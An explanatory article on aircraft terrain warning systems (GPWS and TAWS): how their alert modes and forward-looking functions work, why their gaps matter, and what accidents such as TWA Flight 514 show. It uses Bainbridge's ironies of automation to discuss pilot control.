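# Terrain warning systems and other automation that increased operators' control

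## Flying a working aircraft into the ground, and what it means to be in control

Ground proximity warning systems are cockpit devices that alert pilots when their aircraft is about to hit the ground, water or an obstacle. The first generation, usually called GPWS, entered airline service in the early 1970s. It relies mainly on a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. The second generation also compares the path ahead with a stored map of the terrain. Regulators call this a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS). Honeywell, which makes the best-known version, sells it as the enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS). Both generations only warn the pilots, who fly the climb away from the ground themselves.

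These devices guard against controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), in which the crew of an airworthy aircraft, with the aircraft under their control, unintentionally fly it into the ground, water or an obstacle. This definition excludes suicides and forced landings, which are intentional, and stalls and structural failures, in which the crew lose control. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule on the second generation of devices, *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), uses a slightly narrower definition, which also requires that the crew showed no apparent awareness of what was about to happen. According to *Aviation Safety*, an article from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, CFIT made up 3 percent of accidents worldwide but nearly a quarter of deaths.

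Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) is puzzling because the pilots can still control the aircraft. In many other crashes, an engine has failed or the crew cannot recover from a stall. In CFIT, the control surfaces all respond, the engines have power in reserve, and in many cases an ordinary climb begun a minute sooner would have prevented the crash. *Breaking the Chain*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, counts CFIT among the most perplexing types of accident for this reason. The crew seem to need only to know where they are in relation to the terrain, yet professional crews kept losing track of their position.

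### TWA Flight 514

Late in the morning of December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was flying from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington with 85 passengers and seven crew. High crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National Airport, so the captain diverted to Dulles, where low cloud, rain and gusty wind meant an instrument approach to runway 12. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aircraft accidents, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the last minutes in its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975).

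At 11:04 the controller cleared the flight for the approach. The aircraft was level at 7,000 feet, 44 nautical miles from the airport, heading towards the runway but not yet on any published part of the approach. The controller gave no minimum altitude. The captain announced that 1,800 feet was "the bottom", and the first officer, who was flying, started down at once. The chart gave 1,800 feet for a point six miles from the airport, but farther out the ground rose almost that high.

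About three minutes later the captain noticed a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet on the chart for a neighbouring route into the same approach. He discussed it with the crew and decided that it did not apply because they were not on that route. They also believed a controller would not clear them for an approach until they were past all the obstructions. Both pilots said they had glimpsed the ground, and the captain expected to see it again in a minute. In the turbulence the first officer let the aircraft sink a little below 1,800 feet. A horn sounded, and the captain said, "Get some power on." The horn sounded again, and the 727 hit the west slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, some 25 nautical miles from Dulles. All 92 people on board died.

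Flight 514 had no GPWS, but its radio altimeter horn served as a crude terrain warning. TWA had directed its pilots to use the altimeter this way on every approach, with one tone when the aircraft came within 500 feet of the terrain and another near 100 feet. On Flight 514 the first tone came seven seconds before impact and the second about one second before. At roughly 230 knots, the aircraft covered less than a kilometre in those seven seconds. The NTSB thought the crew should have realised they were too close to the ground for that stage of the approach, but that they probably could not have reacted faster.

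The investigators found no sign that the aircraft had malfunctioned, and they split three to two over the cause. The majority blamed the crew's decision to descend, which they traced to unclear air traffic control procedures and a misunderstanding between pilots and controllers about who was responsible for what. The two dissenting members blamed the controller for not giving an altitude restriction, and the captain for neither keeping to the charted minimum altitude nor asking about the clearance. On either account, the pilots could fly the aircraft normally.

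### Authority and effective control

"Control" has two meanings here. *Authority* is the power to move the controls and make the final decision about what the machine does. *Effective control* is the operator's chance of achieving the outcome they intend, given what they know and the time they have.

The captain of Flight 514 had full authority over the aircraft. US regulations made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. FAA witnesses cited this at the public hearing, testifying that pilots did not need to know which radar services they were receiving because the pilot always kept ultimate responsibility for staying clear of terrain. At any moment between 11:04 and the first horn, the captain could have ordered the first officer to level off, and the aircraft would have levelled off. But he had no reason to give the order, because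 he believed that the descent was safe. When he finally had a reason, only seven seconds remained, which was apparently not enough time.

Other crews had the same authority on the same approach and landed safely. About half an hour before the crash, the captain of another airliner, also far from the airport and without an altitude restriction, asked the controller for the minimum altitude at his position. The controller told him and offered a radar-guided approach, and he landed normally. About six weeks earlier, a third crew had made much the same mistake as Flight 514. They descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, landed without incident, and realized what they had done only after they were on the ground. They got the outcome they wanted, but it would be odd to say that they had been in control of it. Effective control is a matter of how likely success is, so a crew with little of it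 can still get a good result by luck.

The definition also depends on what the operator knows. Information written down in the cockpit is not enough, because then every operator with a good manual would be in full control. The approach chart held enough information to save Flight 514, and the NTSB majority said it should have shown the captain that 1,800 feet was unsafe. He looked at it several times without recognizing the danger.

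The NTSB also described how pilots had come to know so little about the ground beneath them. Before radar, the pilot alone kept track of the aircraft's position relative to the terrain and reported it by radio. Radar showed controllers where each aircraft was, and newer equipment also showed its altitude and speed. Controllers used this information to direct aircraft off the published routes, and worked with minimum altitudes that the pilots did not have. Traffic flowed better, but pilots came to depend on the service and knew less about their position, even though they still had the final authority. Some testified that they frequently did not know exactly where they were in relation to the obstacles on their charts.

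### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known general argument of this kind comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It deals mostly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

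Taking over from automation is hard, partly because manual skill decays without use, especially the fine sense of how much to move a control and when. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may therefore be a novice again, and may make the process swing around its target when trying to steady it. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average and a lighter workload, but are likely to have neither.

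Bainbridge thought it was close to impossible for people to monitor an automatic system effectively. She cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the largest investment in training to keep that human ready.

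People ran the radar service at Dulles, so it is not quite a case of what Bainbridge described, but the pattern is similar. Pilots had handed over a task they used to perform constantly, their grasp of the terrain weakened, and the responsibility returned to them at a bad moment without anyone telling them.

### Zero-sum and positive-sum

Bainbridge can easily be read as taking a *zero-sum* view of automation, in which the operator loses whatever control the machine gains. This is often true of authority, almost by definition, since a pilot and a computer cannot both have the final say over the same control surface. Her argument suggests that operators can also lose effective control, even when they keep their authority. An operator may be free to switch to manual at any time and still lack the skill, knowledge and mental picture needed for that to help.

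On the opposite, *positive-sum* view, the operator's effective control rises as the machine's capability does. Terrain warnings are a plausible example. In its 2000 rule, the FAA said that second-generation systems warn crews much earlier, by sound and on a display, and so give them more time to make smooth, gradual corrections. It also cited greater "situational awareness", meaning the crew's grasp of where they are and what surrounds them. The crew of Flight 514 lacked both knowledge and time, and a warning can supply both without taking any authority from the pilots. However, the FAA was defending a rule that many aircraft operators had opposed, and it was describing what the equipment is meant to do. The evidence for whether pilots actually gain control lies in how they respond to the warnings and in the accident record.

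Bainbridge's position is less pessimistic than the zero-sum reading. Because people are bad at watching for rare events, she concluded that a machine must do it for them, through automatic alarms with sound signals and "if necessary even alarms on alarms". A terrain warning fits that description closely, since it detects something most crews will seldom or never meet. Nominally, it takes no task away from them, since they must still navigate, read the chart and fly. In her account, skills fade when a machine takes over work the operator used to practise, and a device that stays silent on an ordinary flight does not obviously take over any such work.

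Some of her other remarks fit the positive-sum view less well. She notes that too many flashing lights confuse operators, and that someone has to notice when the alarm itself has stopped working. She reports one study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. She also sees little sense in having a computer give instructions to a person who only carries them out, since the computer could drive a more reliable mechanism directly. A warning to climb immediately is close to such an instruction, which raises the question of why the pilot, rather than the computer, should pull up. Finally, crews might come to rely on the warning as they had relied on radar and keep less track of the terrain themselves, and the definitions alone cannot settle whether they would.

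### From one engineer's device to a worldwide requirement

Don Bateman, a Canadian-born engineer at a company that later became part of Honeywell, began work on a ground proximity warning system in the late 1960s, and a few airlines fitted it voluntarily in the early 1970s. The FAA published its requirement for large US airliners on December 18, 1974, seventeen days after Flight 514 crashed, and gave airlines until December 1975 to comply. AOPA says the crash finally prompted the rule, while the FAA credits accident studies from the early 1970s and NTSB recommendations. Seventeen days is very little time to write a federal regulation, so the crash probably sped up a rule that was already in progress.

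ICAO's council adopted the international GPWS standard in December 1977, in *Amendment 12 to the International Standards and Recommended Practices Operation of Aircraft* (1977), though the standard is usually dated to 1979. It required GPWS on turbine-engined aircraft above 15,000 kilograms, or with room for more than 30 passengers, if they received their first certificate of airworthiness on or after July 1, 1979. For older aircraft, ICAO only recommended GPWS until a wider standard took effect in January 1999.

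Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman* recounts that by the early 1990s Bateman was working on a successor that would use digital maps. The first enhanced system appeared in 1996. In March 2000, the FAA made TAWS compulsory for turbine-powered aeroplanes with six or more passenger seats, and existing aircraft had until March 29, 2005, to comply. ICAO required a forward-looking system by January 1, 2007, on all turbine-engined aeroplanes in international commercial service that were above 5,700 kilograms or had room for more than nine passengers.

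## How the first ground proximity warnings worked

The device that US airlines had to fit by December 1975 was a computer that compared readings from the aircraft's other instruments with fixed limits.

### Inputs and alert boundaries

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* (1976), which set the conditions for approval in Britain, lists five sources of data. The radio altimeter measures height above the ground, up to about 2,500 feet, by bouncing a signal off it. A barometric sensor measures the descent rate from changes in air pressure. One switch shows whether the landing gear is down, and another whether the crew have set the flaps for landing. The fifth source, the instrument landing system (ILS) receiver, measures how far the aircraft is above or below the glideslope, a radio beam sent up from the runway area at the correct descent angle.

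The computer also calculates the closure rate, which is how fast the radio height is shrinking. This can differ greatly from the descent rate. An aircraft flying level towards a hillside has a descent rate of zero, but its closure rate may be thousands of feet per minute because the ground beneath it is rising.

Each alerting function, or mode, compares height above the ground with at least one other quantity. On a graph of the two, a boundary separates acceptable combinations from dangerous ones, and the alert sounds when the aircraft crosses it. Engineers need to place the boundary so that the alert leaves time for a climb but doesn't sound during ordinary flying. The UK Civil Aviation Authority wanted at least 20 seconds between warning and impact. It accepted that this was not always possible without too many nuisance alerts, which follow the system's rules but sound when there is no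 real danger. It thought less than 10 seconds could often be inadequate, though 5 might be enough on final approach, where crews react quickly.

The FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems (GPWS)* (1974) specified two "whoops", each sweeping from 400 to 800 hertz in 0.3 seconds, followed by a spoken "Pull-up" or "Terrain". The cycle took about 1.4 seconds and repeated until the danger had passed, while a red light showed the same word. The British standard used "PULL UP" for all of Modes 1 to 4, so crews heard what to do but not whether they were descending too fast or approaching a hill. The standard also required the device to stay silent during a stall warning, because raising the nose would make a stall worse. Crews could switch the whole system off, normally at its circuit breaker.

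### Modes 1 to 5

The fullest published figures come from Honeywell's *Mark V and Mark VII EGPWS Pilot's Guide* (2011). The guide covers a second-generation device, which refines the original modes and gives most of them their own spoken warnings. Some of its limits therefore differ from those of the 1970s. *Class A Terrain Awareness Warning System (TAWS) for Offshore Helicopter Operations* (Clapp and Howson, 2017) explains that aeroplanes now rely mainly on a terrain database for warnings, so designers have set the older modes' thresholds low to limit false alerts.

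Mode 1 compares the barometric descent rate with height above the ground, regardless of gear and flap position. The boundary on the FAA's 1974 curve extends up to 2,450 feet, where a descent of 4,900 feet per minute, 30 seconds from impact, sets off the alert. Closer to the ground, a slower descent triggers it. One early version used a straight-line boundary that dropped to 1,300 feet per minute at a height of 50 feet, just over two seconds from impact. Later devices have two boundaries. A US Army aircraft manual, *TM 1-1510-225-10*, describes a voice that repeats "Sink rate" every 0.75 seconds after the aircraft crosses the outer boundary, and "Whoop, whoop, pull up" after it crosses the inner one. In Honeywell's version, "SINKRATE" normally repeats only when the aircraft has lost another 20 percent of its height.

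Mode 2 compares height with the closure rate, so it can respond to rising ground even when the aircraft is not descending. The patent *Terrain Closure Warning System with Altitude Rate Signal Conditioning* gives a warning boundary in two parts. Between 50 and 1,500 feet, the closure rate needed for a warning rises almost linearly from 2,000 to 3,900 feet per minute. From 1,500 to 1,800 feet, it rises by about 700 feet per minute for every 100 feet of height. Honeywell's boundary extends higher as airspeed increases from 220 to 310 knots, which gives faster aircraft more time. The crew first hear the caution "TERRAIN, TERRAIN", which is the lower level of alert. If the aircraft continues into the danger zone, they hear the warning "PULL UP".

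The closure rate is hard to measure accurately because radio height fluctuates over rough ground. The circuit in the *Terrain Closure Warning System with Altitude Rate Signal Conditioning* patent limits the rate from the radio altimeter, then filters out rapid fluctuations. It takes the quicker changes from the barometric sensor instead and adds the two signals together. In earlier designs, when an aircraft flew fast over ground that sloped away, the filter built up a signal of increasing clearance. When the ground rose again, the new signal first had to cancel the old one, which delayed the warning. The patented improvement limits readings from downward slopes more tightly than those from upward slopes. When the flaps are down, it applies the same limit to both, because the delay matters mainly at high speed.

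Mode 3 warns of even a small loss of height in the minutes after takeoff or an abandoned landing, when the aircraft should be climbing. On the FAA's curve, a descent of 100 feet per minute triggers the warning at 50 feet above the ground. The threshold rises to 500 feet per minute at 700 feet, where the mode's coverage ends. Honeywell's version instead measures how much height the aircraft has lost, and allows a larger loss the higher it is. The crew hear "DON'T SINK, DON'T SINK" until the aircraft is climbing again.

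An aircraft can also get too low without descending quickly or meeting steep ground. Mode 4 detects this by comparing radio height with a minimum that depends on the landing gear and flaps. The 1970s standards covered flight below 500 feet when the aircraft was not ready to land, and Honeywell made the minimum depend on airspeed too. With gear and flaps up, the minimum is 500 feet at speeds up to 190 knots, then rises steadily to 1,000 feet at 250 knots. Below 190 knots the system calls "TOO LOW GEAR", since the crew may be landing and have forgotten to lower the wheels. At higher speeds it calls "TOO LOW TERRAIN". Once the gear is down but the flaps are not yet set for landing, the minimum below 159 knots drops to 245 feet, and the call at those speeds is "TOO LOW FLAPS".

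Fixed minimums would not work just after takeoff, when every aircraft is low. Honeywell's device therefore sets a floor at 75 percent of the radio height, averaged over the previous 15 seconds. An aircraft that has averaged 400 feet has a floor of 300 feet. The floor can rise to a limit of 500 feet at low speeds and 1,000 feet at 250 knots, but it cannot fall. If gently rising ground brings the radio height down to the floor, the voice calls "TOO LOW TERRAIN", even if the closure rate is too small to trigger Mode 2.

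Mode 5 measures how far the aircraft has dropped below the glideslope, in dots marked on the pilots' glideslope indicator. In Honeywell's version, the first alert sounds below 1,000 feet when the aircraft is 1.3 dots low. It says "GLIDESLOPE" at half volume and repeats faster as the deviation grows. Below 300 feet and at 2 dots or more, a louder "GLIDESLOPE, GLIDESLOPE" sounds every three seconds. The FAA did not require this mode in 1974, though some airlines had already installed it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority wanted it by October 1977, but expected more nuisance alerts from it than from the other modes, because pilots sometimes leave the glideslope deliberately, for example to switch to a parallel runway. It asked for a separate off switch and a less compelling message, so that these alerts would not make crews doubt "PULL UP".

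Later devices added Mode 6, which calls out heights and steep bank angles, and Mode 7, which warns of windshear, a sudden change in the wind.

### Level flight towards rising ground

Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 250 knots, about 422 feet per second, with its gear and flaps up. The ground ahead begins to rise by one foot for every five feet of distance. Each second, the ground beneath the aircraft rises by a fifth of the distance flown, about 84 feet, so the closure rate is about 5,060 feet per minute. If the aircraft is 1,500 feet above the ground, it will hit the slope in about 18 seconds.

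The alert should sound a little before that point. On the patented Mode 2 boundary, the threshold at 1,500 feet is 3,900 feet per minute, and the aircraft is closing 1,160 feet per minute faster than that. The threshold rises by 700 feet per minute for each 100 feet of height, so the aircraft crosses the boundary about 166 feet higher, at about 1,670 feet above the ground, with roughly 20 seconds left before impact.

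That meets the British target of 20 seconds, but the slope in this example is close to the best case for the device. The same calculation gives very different results for other slopes, assuming that the aircraft stays level at 250 knots, the slope continues up to its height and the filter causes no delay:

| Slope of the ground | Closure rate (feet per minute) | Height at the Mode 2 boundary (feet) | Seconds to impact |
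|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2,530 | 460 | 11 |
| 1 in 5 | 5,060 | 1,670 | 20 |
| 1 in 3 | 8,440 | 1,800 | 13 |
| 1 in 1 | 25,300 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 5 in 1 (near-vertical) | 126,600 | 1,800 | 0.9 |

On the gentlest slope, the boundary is low, so the warning comes late. Mode 4 helps slightly, since its minimum was 500 feet even in the 1970s. On slopes steeper than about one in four, the closure rate is beyond the top of the boundary, so the warning always starts at 1,800 feet. The time left then shrinks as the slope steepens, and falls below 10 seconds on a steep hillside of about one in 2.3.

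These times are also somewhat optimistic. The UK Civil Aviation Authority noted that the smoothing needed to prevent nuisance warnings delays the alert, and delays it further when the closure rate is still increasing, as it does when flat ground turns into a hill. The crew also need time to react and then to reach a sufficient rate of climb. On the one-in-five slope, the aircraft keeps getting closer to the ground until it is climbing at 5,060 feet per minute or the slope ends.

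TWA Flight 514 gives a rough real-world comparison. Its radio altimeter horn sounded about 500 feet above the ground, seven seconds before impact, so the aircraft and the ground were closing at an average of about 4,300 feet per minute. The Mode 2 threshold at 500 feet is about 2,600 feet per minute, so a GPWS would probably have sounded before the horn did. How much earlier depends on the shape of the ground the aircraft had just crossed.

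### A near-vertical ridge

The last row of the table shows the first structural gap in GPWS. If the same aircraft flies 1,000 feet above a flat valley floor towards a ridge that rises five feet for every foot of horizontal distance, its radio height stays at 1,000 feet and its closure rate stays at zero until it passes over the base of the ridge. Mode 2 gives no warning before then, even when the ridge fills the windscreen. At that point the rock face at the aircraft's own height is 200 feet ahead, and the aircraft reaches it in about half a second.

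Engineers could not fix this by adjusting the boundary. Even raising it to 2,500 feet, the altimeter's limit, would have given an aircraft high enough to benefit only about a third of a second more on a ridge this steep. A faster computer would not have helped much either, because the altimeter points down rather than toward the terrain ahead. *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), from the airlines' trade association IATA, cites several studies of pilot response times indicating that alerts in the last five seconds come too late for the crew and aircraft to respond effectively. ICAO names sharply rising terrain as a particular weakness of the original system for the same reason.

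### A steady descent short of the runway

The second gap comes from the design, not the sensor. A device that treated all low flight as dangerous would sound at every landing, so designers used the gear and flaps to tell a landing from a mistake. In one patented design, *Aircraft ground proximity warning instrument*, lowering the gear blocks the warning at modest descent rates, such as those under 1,400 feet per minute at a height of 480 feet. In the British standard, Mode 4 switches off altogether once the gear and landing flaps are both down.

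Suppose a crew misjudges its distance from the airport and starts down five miles too early, in cloud, over flat farmland. The gear and flaps are set for landing, and the aircraft is descending at a normal three-degree angle and 140 knots, so it loses about 740 feet per minute. That is too slow for Mode 1, even near the ground. Since the land is flat, the closure rate is also 740 feet per minute, well short of the 2,000 that Mode 2 needs. Mode 3 does not apply because the aircraft has not just taken off or abandoned a landing, and Mode 4 is off. Mode 5 could catch the error, but it needs a glideslope signal, which many approaches do not have. On those approaches, the aircraft can fly into a field without setting off any of the five modes.

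The readings are the same as on a good landing until impact, because none of the five inputs shows where the aircraft or the runway is. The crew cannot take the lack of a warning as a sign that they are in the right place, since a correct approach would also produce no warning.

Rising ground might still set off Mode 2 during landing, but designers made that mode less sensitive then too. In the *Terrain Closure Warning System with Altitude Rate Signal Conditioning* patent, lowering the flaps prevents any Mode 2 warning above about 789 feet. In Honeywell's later version, the crew hear only "TERRAIN" from this mode, not "PULL UP", if both gear and flaps are set for landing.

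Closing either gap required the aircraft's position and a stored map of the ground and runways, both of which later devices have. A committee of RTCA, a US body that writes standards for aircraft electronics, described Mode 2 as a backup to forward-looking alerts (RTCA, 2015).

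## How terrain awareness systems look ahead

TAWS keeps the older modes and adds a check of the terrain ahead, which a radio altimeter cannot provide. The computer determines the aircraft's position, projects its path, compares that path with a stored map, and alerts the crew if the clearance is too small. The 2002 revision of TSO-C151, the FAA's technical standard for the equipment, requires the system to be able to update its alerts at least once a second.

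### From position to alert

The aircraft's horizontal position comes from either a satellite receiver or the flight management system, a navigation computer that combines data from several sensors. If the aircraft could be anywhere within a wide circle, the terrain awareness system has to check the ground under the whole circle, including hills that the aircraft will miss. The FAA warns that this produces more nuisance alerts, so designers have to inhibit or weaken the system in some situations when the position is inaccurate.

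The map is a grid of cells, each with an elevation. Within 30 nautical miles of any airport with a runway of at least 3,500 feet, the cells should measure 30 arc-seconds, which is half a nautical mile from north to south. Closer to the airport, and especially among mountains, the FAA asks for cells half that size or smaller. The database also includes runways, and manufacturers may add obstacles such as towers.

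The computer then searches a volume of air around the projected path. The volume extends ahead of the aircraft, to both sides and some distance below, and it widens when the aircraft turns. There are two kinds of threat. If the ground ahead is higher than the aircraft, the system must alert when it predicts an impact or too small a clearance. If the aircraft is above the ground ahead, the system must alert when the predicted clearance falls below a minimum that depends on the phase of flight:

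| Phase of flight | Clearance in published procedures (feet) | Alert minimum, level flight (feet) | Alert minimum, descending (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route | 1,000 | 700 | 500 |
| Intermediate part of the approach | 500 | 350 | 300 |
| Final approach | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| Departure | 48 per nautical mile | 100 | 100 |

En route and on approach, the alert minimums are well below the terrain clearances built into published procedures, so a crew that flies the procedure correctly should hear no alerts.

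The system has two envelopes. The caution envelope extends farther ahead, and terrain inside it produces an amber message and a call such as "CAUTION, TERRAIN". Terrain inside the shorter warning envelope produces a red message and "TERRAIN, TERRAIN, PULL UP". The FAA lets manufacturers choose how many seconds ahead each envelope extends, and tests whether the alerts come early enough to be useful but not so early that they become a nuisance.

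One of those tests shows how little room there can be between warning too late and warning too early. An aircraft is descending en route at 4,000 feet per minute, and the crew intend to level off 1,000 feet above the terrain. The FAA assumes that an alerted pilot takes three seconds to react, during which the aircraft descends 200 feet, and then pulls up gently, losing another 278 feet. The aircraft must still clear the ground by 500 feet, so the warning has to come at 978 feet or higher. But a normal level-off at that descent rate begins 800 feet early, at 1,800 feet above the terrain, and an alert above that height would interrupt ordinary flying. The alert must therefore come within a band of about 820 feet, which the aircraft crosses in 12 seconds. At 1,000 feet per minute, the same calculation gives 38 seconds.

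### The near-vertical ridge again

The older GPWS gave an aircraft flying level at 250 knots about half a second's warning of a near-vertical ridge. An FAA test for terrain awareness systems uses a similar case, with an aircraft flying level at 250 knots and a terrain cell 1,000 feet above it. The alert must come early enough for the aircraft to clear the cell if the pilot reacts in one second, pulls up with an extra 0.25 g, and then holds a six-degree climb.

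Those figures give a minimum warning time of about 26 seconds, so at 250 knots the alert must sound when the ridge is still 1.8 nautical miles away. At that speed, or 422 feet per second, an extra 0.25 g raises the flight path by about 1.1 degrees per second. The aircraft takes 5.5 seconds to reach six degrees and gains about 120 feet in that time. It then climbs at 44 feet per second, so the remaining 880 feet take another 20 seconds. The pilot's one second accounts for the rest.

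The warning time needed depends mainly on how far the aircraft has to climb. The slope of the ridge, which mattered so much for GPWS, hardly matters here, because the computer reads the height of the crest from the map. A crest 2,000 feet above the aircraft would require about 49 seconds of warning at the same climb angle. A slower reaction matters less, since taking three seconds to react instead of one adds only two seconds. These times are minimums for a gentle pull-up, and the escape manoeuvre, at full thrust, will probably be steeper.

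### Clearance floors around the runway

Looking ahead does not by itself solve the other problem with GPWS, the steady descent into flat ground short of the runway. Every landing is a descent towards terrain, so the forward-looking alerts have to become less sensitive near an airport. According to the FAA, about a third of CFIT accidents happen on final approach, when the aircraft is ready to land and descending at a normal rate. Don Bateman of Honeywell called such accidents the "Achilles heel" of GPWS. The trade magazine Aviation Today reported that he had counted 26 of them since 1990, all involving jets with a working first-generation system and all within ten miles of the runway. More than 1,200 people died in these accidents.

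The FAA therefore requires a premature descent alert, which depends on how far the aircraft is from the runway. Honeywell's main version is the terrain clearance floor, an imaginary surface around each runway that slopes down towards it. *Serious incident to the AIRBUS A320 registered 9H-EMU* (2024), a report by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes how it works. The computer takes the runway's location from the database and measures the aircraft's height with the radio altimeter. If the aircraft sinks below the floor, the crew hear "TOO LOW TERRAIN", and hear it again each time the aircraft loses another 20 percent of its height. The alert works with the gear and flaps set for landing. It also works when there is no runway nearby, so it can warn a crew trying to land in the wrong place.

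Radio height can be misleading when the runway is higher than the land around it. If a runway sits on a plateau 800 feet above a valley, an aircraft approaching over the valley at 200 feet below runway level still has a radio height of 600 feet and may be above the terrain clearance floor. Honeywell's second surface, the runway field clearance floor, covers this case by using the aircraft's height above the runway.

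A crash near Zurich in November 2001 shows how the floors and the forward-looking alerts can work together. A Crossair regional jet that was set up for landing descended below its minimum altitude in the dark and hit trees about three nautical miles short of the runway, killing 24 of the 33 people on board. Its GPWS was working but gave no warning. According to an estimate in Aviation Today, the crew would have heard "TOO LOW TERRAIN" from the enhanced system 17 seconds before the first trees and "PULL UP" two seconds later.

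Both floors have to end short of the runway, or the system would sound an alert at every landing. They must also stay low near the runway, because the FAA does not want alerts when pilots manoeuvre visually within two miles of it with 300 feet of clearance. This roughly limits the warning time for a shallow descent over flat ground. An aircraft sinking at a normal 740 feet per minute takes about 24 seconds to descend 300 feet, so a crew who stray low within two miles cannot expect much more warning than that, and a faster descent shortens it further.

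### Geometric altitude

The forward-looking function needs the aircraft's altitude as well as its position. The altitude usually comes from the barometric altimeter, which converts air pressure into altitude. Pressure at sea level changes with the weather, so the crew have to enter the current local value. If they enter a value 10 hectopascals too high, the aircraft is about 280 feet lower than the altimeter shows.

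A terrain awareness computer that uses the pilot's barometric altimeter is subject to the altimeter's errors. Bateman explained to Aviation Today that the altimeter, the forward-looking alerts and the terrain display will then match one another but be wrong. He estimated that barometric errors contributed to a quarter of CFIT accidents, and criticised the FAA's standard for allowing the forward-looking function to depend on barometric altitude.

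Honeywell's solution was geometric altitude, which draws on the satellite receiver's altitude and estimated vertical accuracy. It does not depend on the pressure setting, but it needs satellite signals, which interference can disrupt. Using the satellite receiver also avoids some errors in horizontal position. Bateman (2008), in *Indispensable Upgrades*, lists several that affect flight management systems, including drift in the calculated position and national charts whose coordinates do not match the terrain database.

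Many aircraft did not get these benefits. Bateman reported that more than half of the 18,000 large jets with Honeywell's system had no direct satellite connection to it, and that many airlines had never updated the database. In 2006, an aircraft with the enhanced system hit power lines about 1,200 metres short of the runway without warning. Bateman estimated that current software and a satellite connection would have given the crew more than 30 seconds of warning.

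### The terrain display

The stored map can also help pilots before anything has gone wrong. The FAA requires the display to let pilots estimate the direction and distance of terrain, and to clearly distinguish ground above the aircraft from ground below. The display can leave out terrain more than 2,000 feet below the aircraft. The FAA permits a single-colour display, but most displays use green, yellow and red for increasingly threatening ground and highlight the cells that have triggered an alert.

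On such a display, the crew of TWA Flight 514 would have seen that the ridge ahead rose to roughly the altitude they were descending to, minutes before they reached it, and could have stopped the descent without a warning. An optional Honeywell function called "peaks" also shows the elevation of the highest ground ahead. According to Bateman, it can help pilots notice when a controller has cleared them to descend too early over mountains.

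However, the terrain display only helps pilots who look at it, and they often have other information to show on the same screen. Bateman recommended that airlines require at least one pilot to display terrain on every departure and arrival. He also estimated that 60 percent of airliners with the enhanced system had not enabled "peaks" and the related obstacle warnings, although this required changing only one wire on the unit.

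### Class A and Class B equipment

The FAA defines two main classes of TAWS. Both must have the forward-looking and premature descent alerts, but Class B omits much of the older system:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking alerts | Required | Required |
| Premature descent alerts | Required | Required |
| Excessive descent rate (Mode 1) | Required | Required |
| Closure with rising ground (Mode 2) | Required | Not required |
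| Loss of height after takeoff (Mode 3) | Required | Required |
| Too low for the gear and flap settings (Mode 4) | Required | Not required |
| Below the glideslope (Mode 5) | Required | Not required |
| "Five hundred" callout | Required | Required |
| Terrain display | Required | Optional |
| Radio altimeter | Required for the older modes | Not required |

*Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006) reproduces the US rules, which require Class A systems on all turbine-powered airliners and on turbine-powered commuter and charter aeroplanes with ten or more passenger seats. Commuter and charter aeroplanes with six to nine seats need at least Class B, as do private aeroplanes with six or more. Private aeroplanes used for firefighting, crop spraying or local parachute flights are exempt.

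Class B is cheaper and simpler, but has less redundancy. It can calculate height above the ground by subtracting the map's terrain elevation from the barometric altitude. If the pressure setting is then wrong, there is no separate radio measurement to reveal the error. For Class A, the FAA considers it essential that the radio altimeter modes and the forward-looking function protect the aircraft independently. The crew must have a switch to turn off the map-based functions if navigation fails, and the older modes must keep working after they do.

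### Guam and Tallahassee

Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit Nimitz Hill in Guam in 1997, about three miles short of the runway. It was the deadliest accident in Bateman's count of crashes by jets with first-generation equipment. Aviation Today reported that the enhanced system would have given the crew more than 50 seconds' warning. The figure is unsourced but appears alongside Bateman's accident data and probably came from Honeywell. At an approach speed of around 150 knots, a plane covers about two nautical miles in 50 seconds, so the first alert would have come roughly five miles from the runway.

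FedEx Flight 1478, a Boeing 727, struck trees and crashed short of the runway during a night visual approach to Tallahassee, Florida, on July 26, 2002. Lights beside the runway indicated that the aircraft was too low, but the crew did not respond to them. The aircraft's GPWS met the requirements of the time but gave no warning. Bateman calculated that the 2008 version of Honeywell's system, connected to a satellite receiver, would have called "TOO LOW TERRAIN" 20 seconds before impact, which he considered enough time to abandon the landing. An earlier version of the enhanced system would also have given no warning, because its floor ended too far from the runway.

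Both figures are reconstructions, and the manufacturer had an interest in the result. The timing of an alert is fairly easy to calculate from a recorded flight path, so the figures are probably about right. It is harder to know whether the crews would have used those seconds well, particularly at Tallahassee, where the crew had already missed one indication that they were low.

### Birmingham

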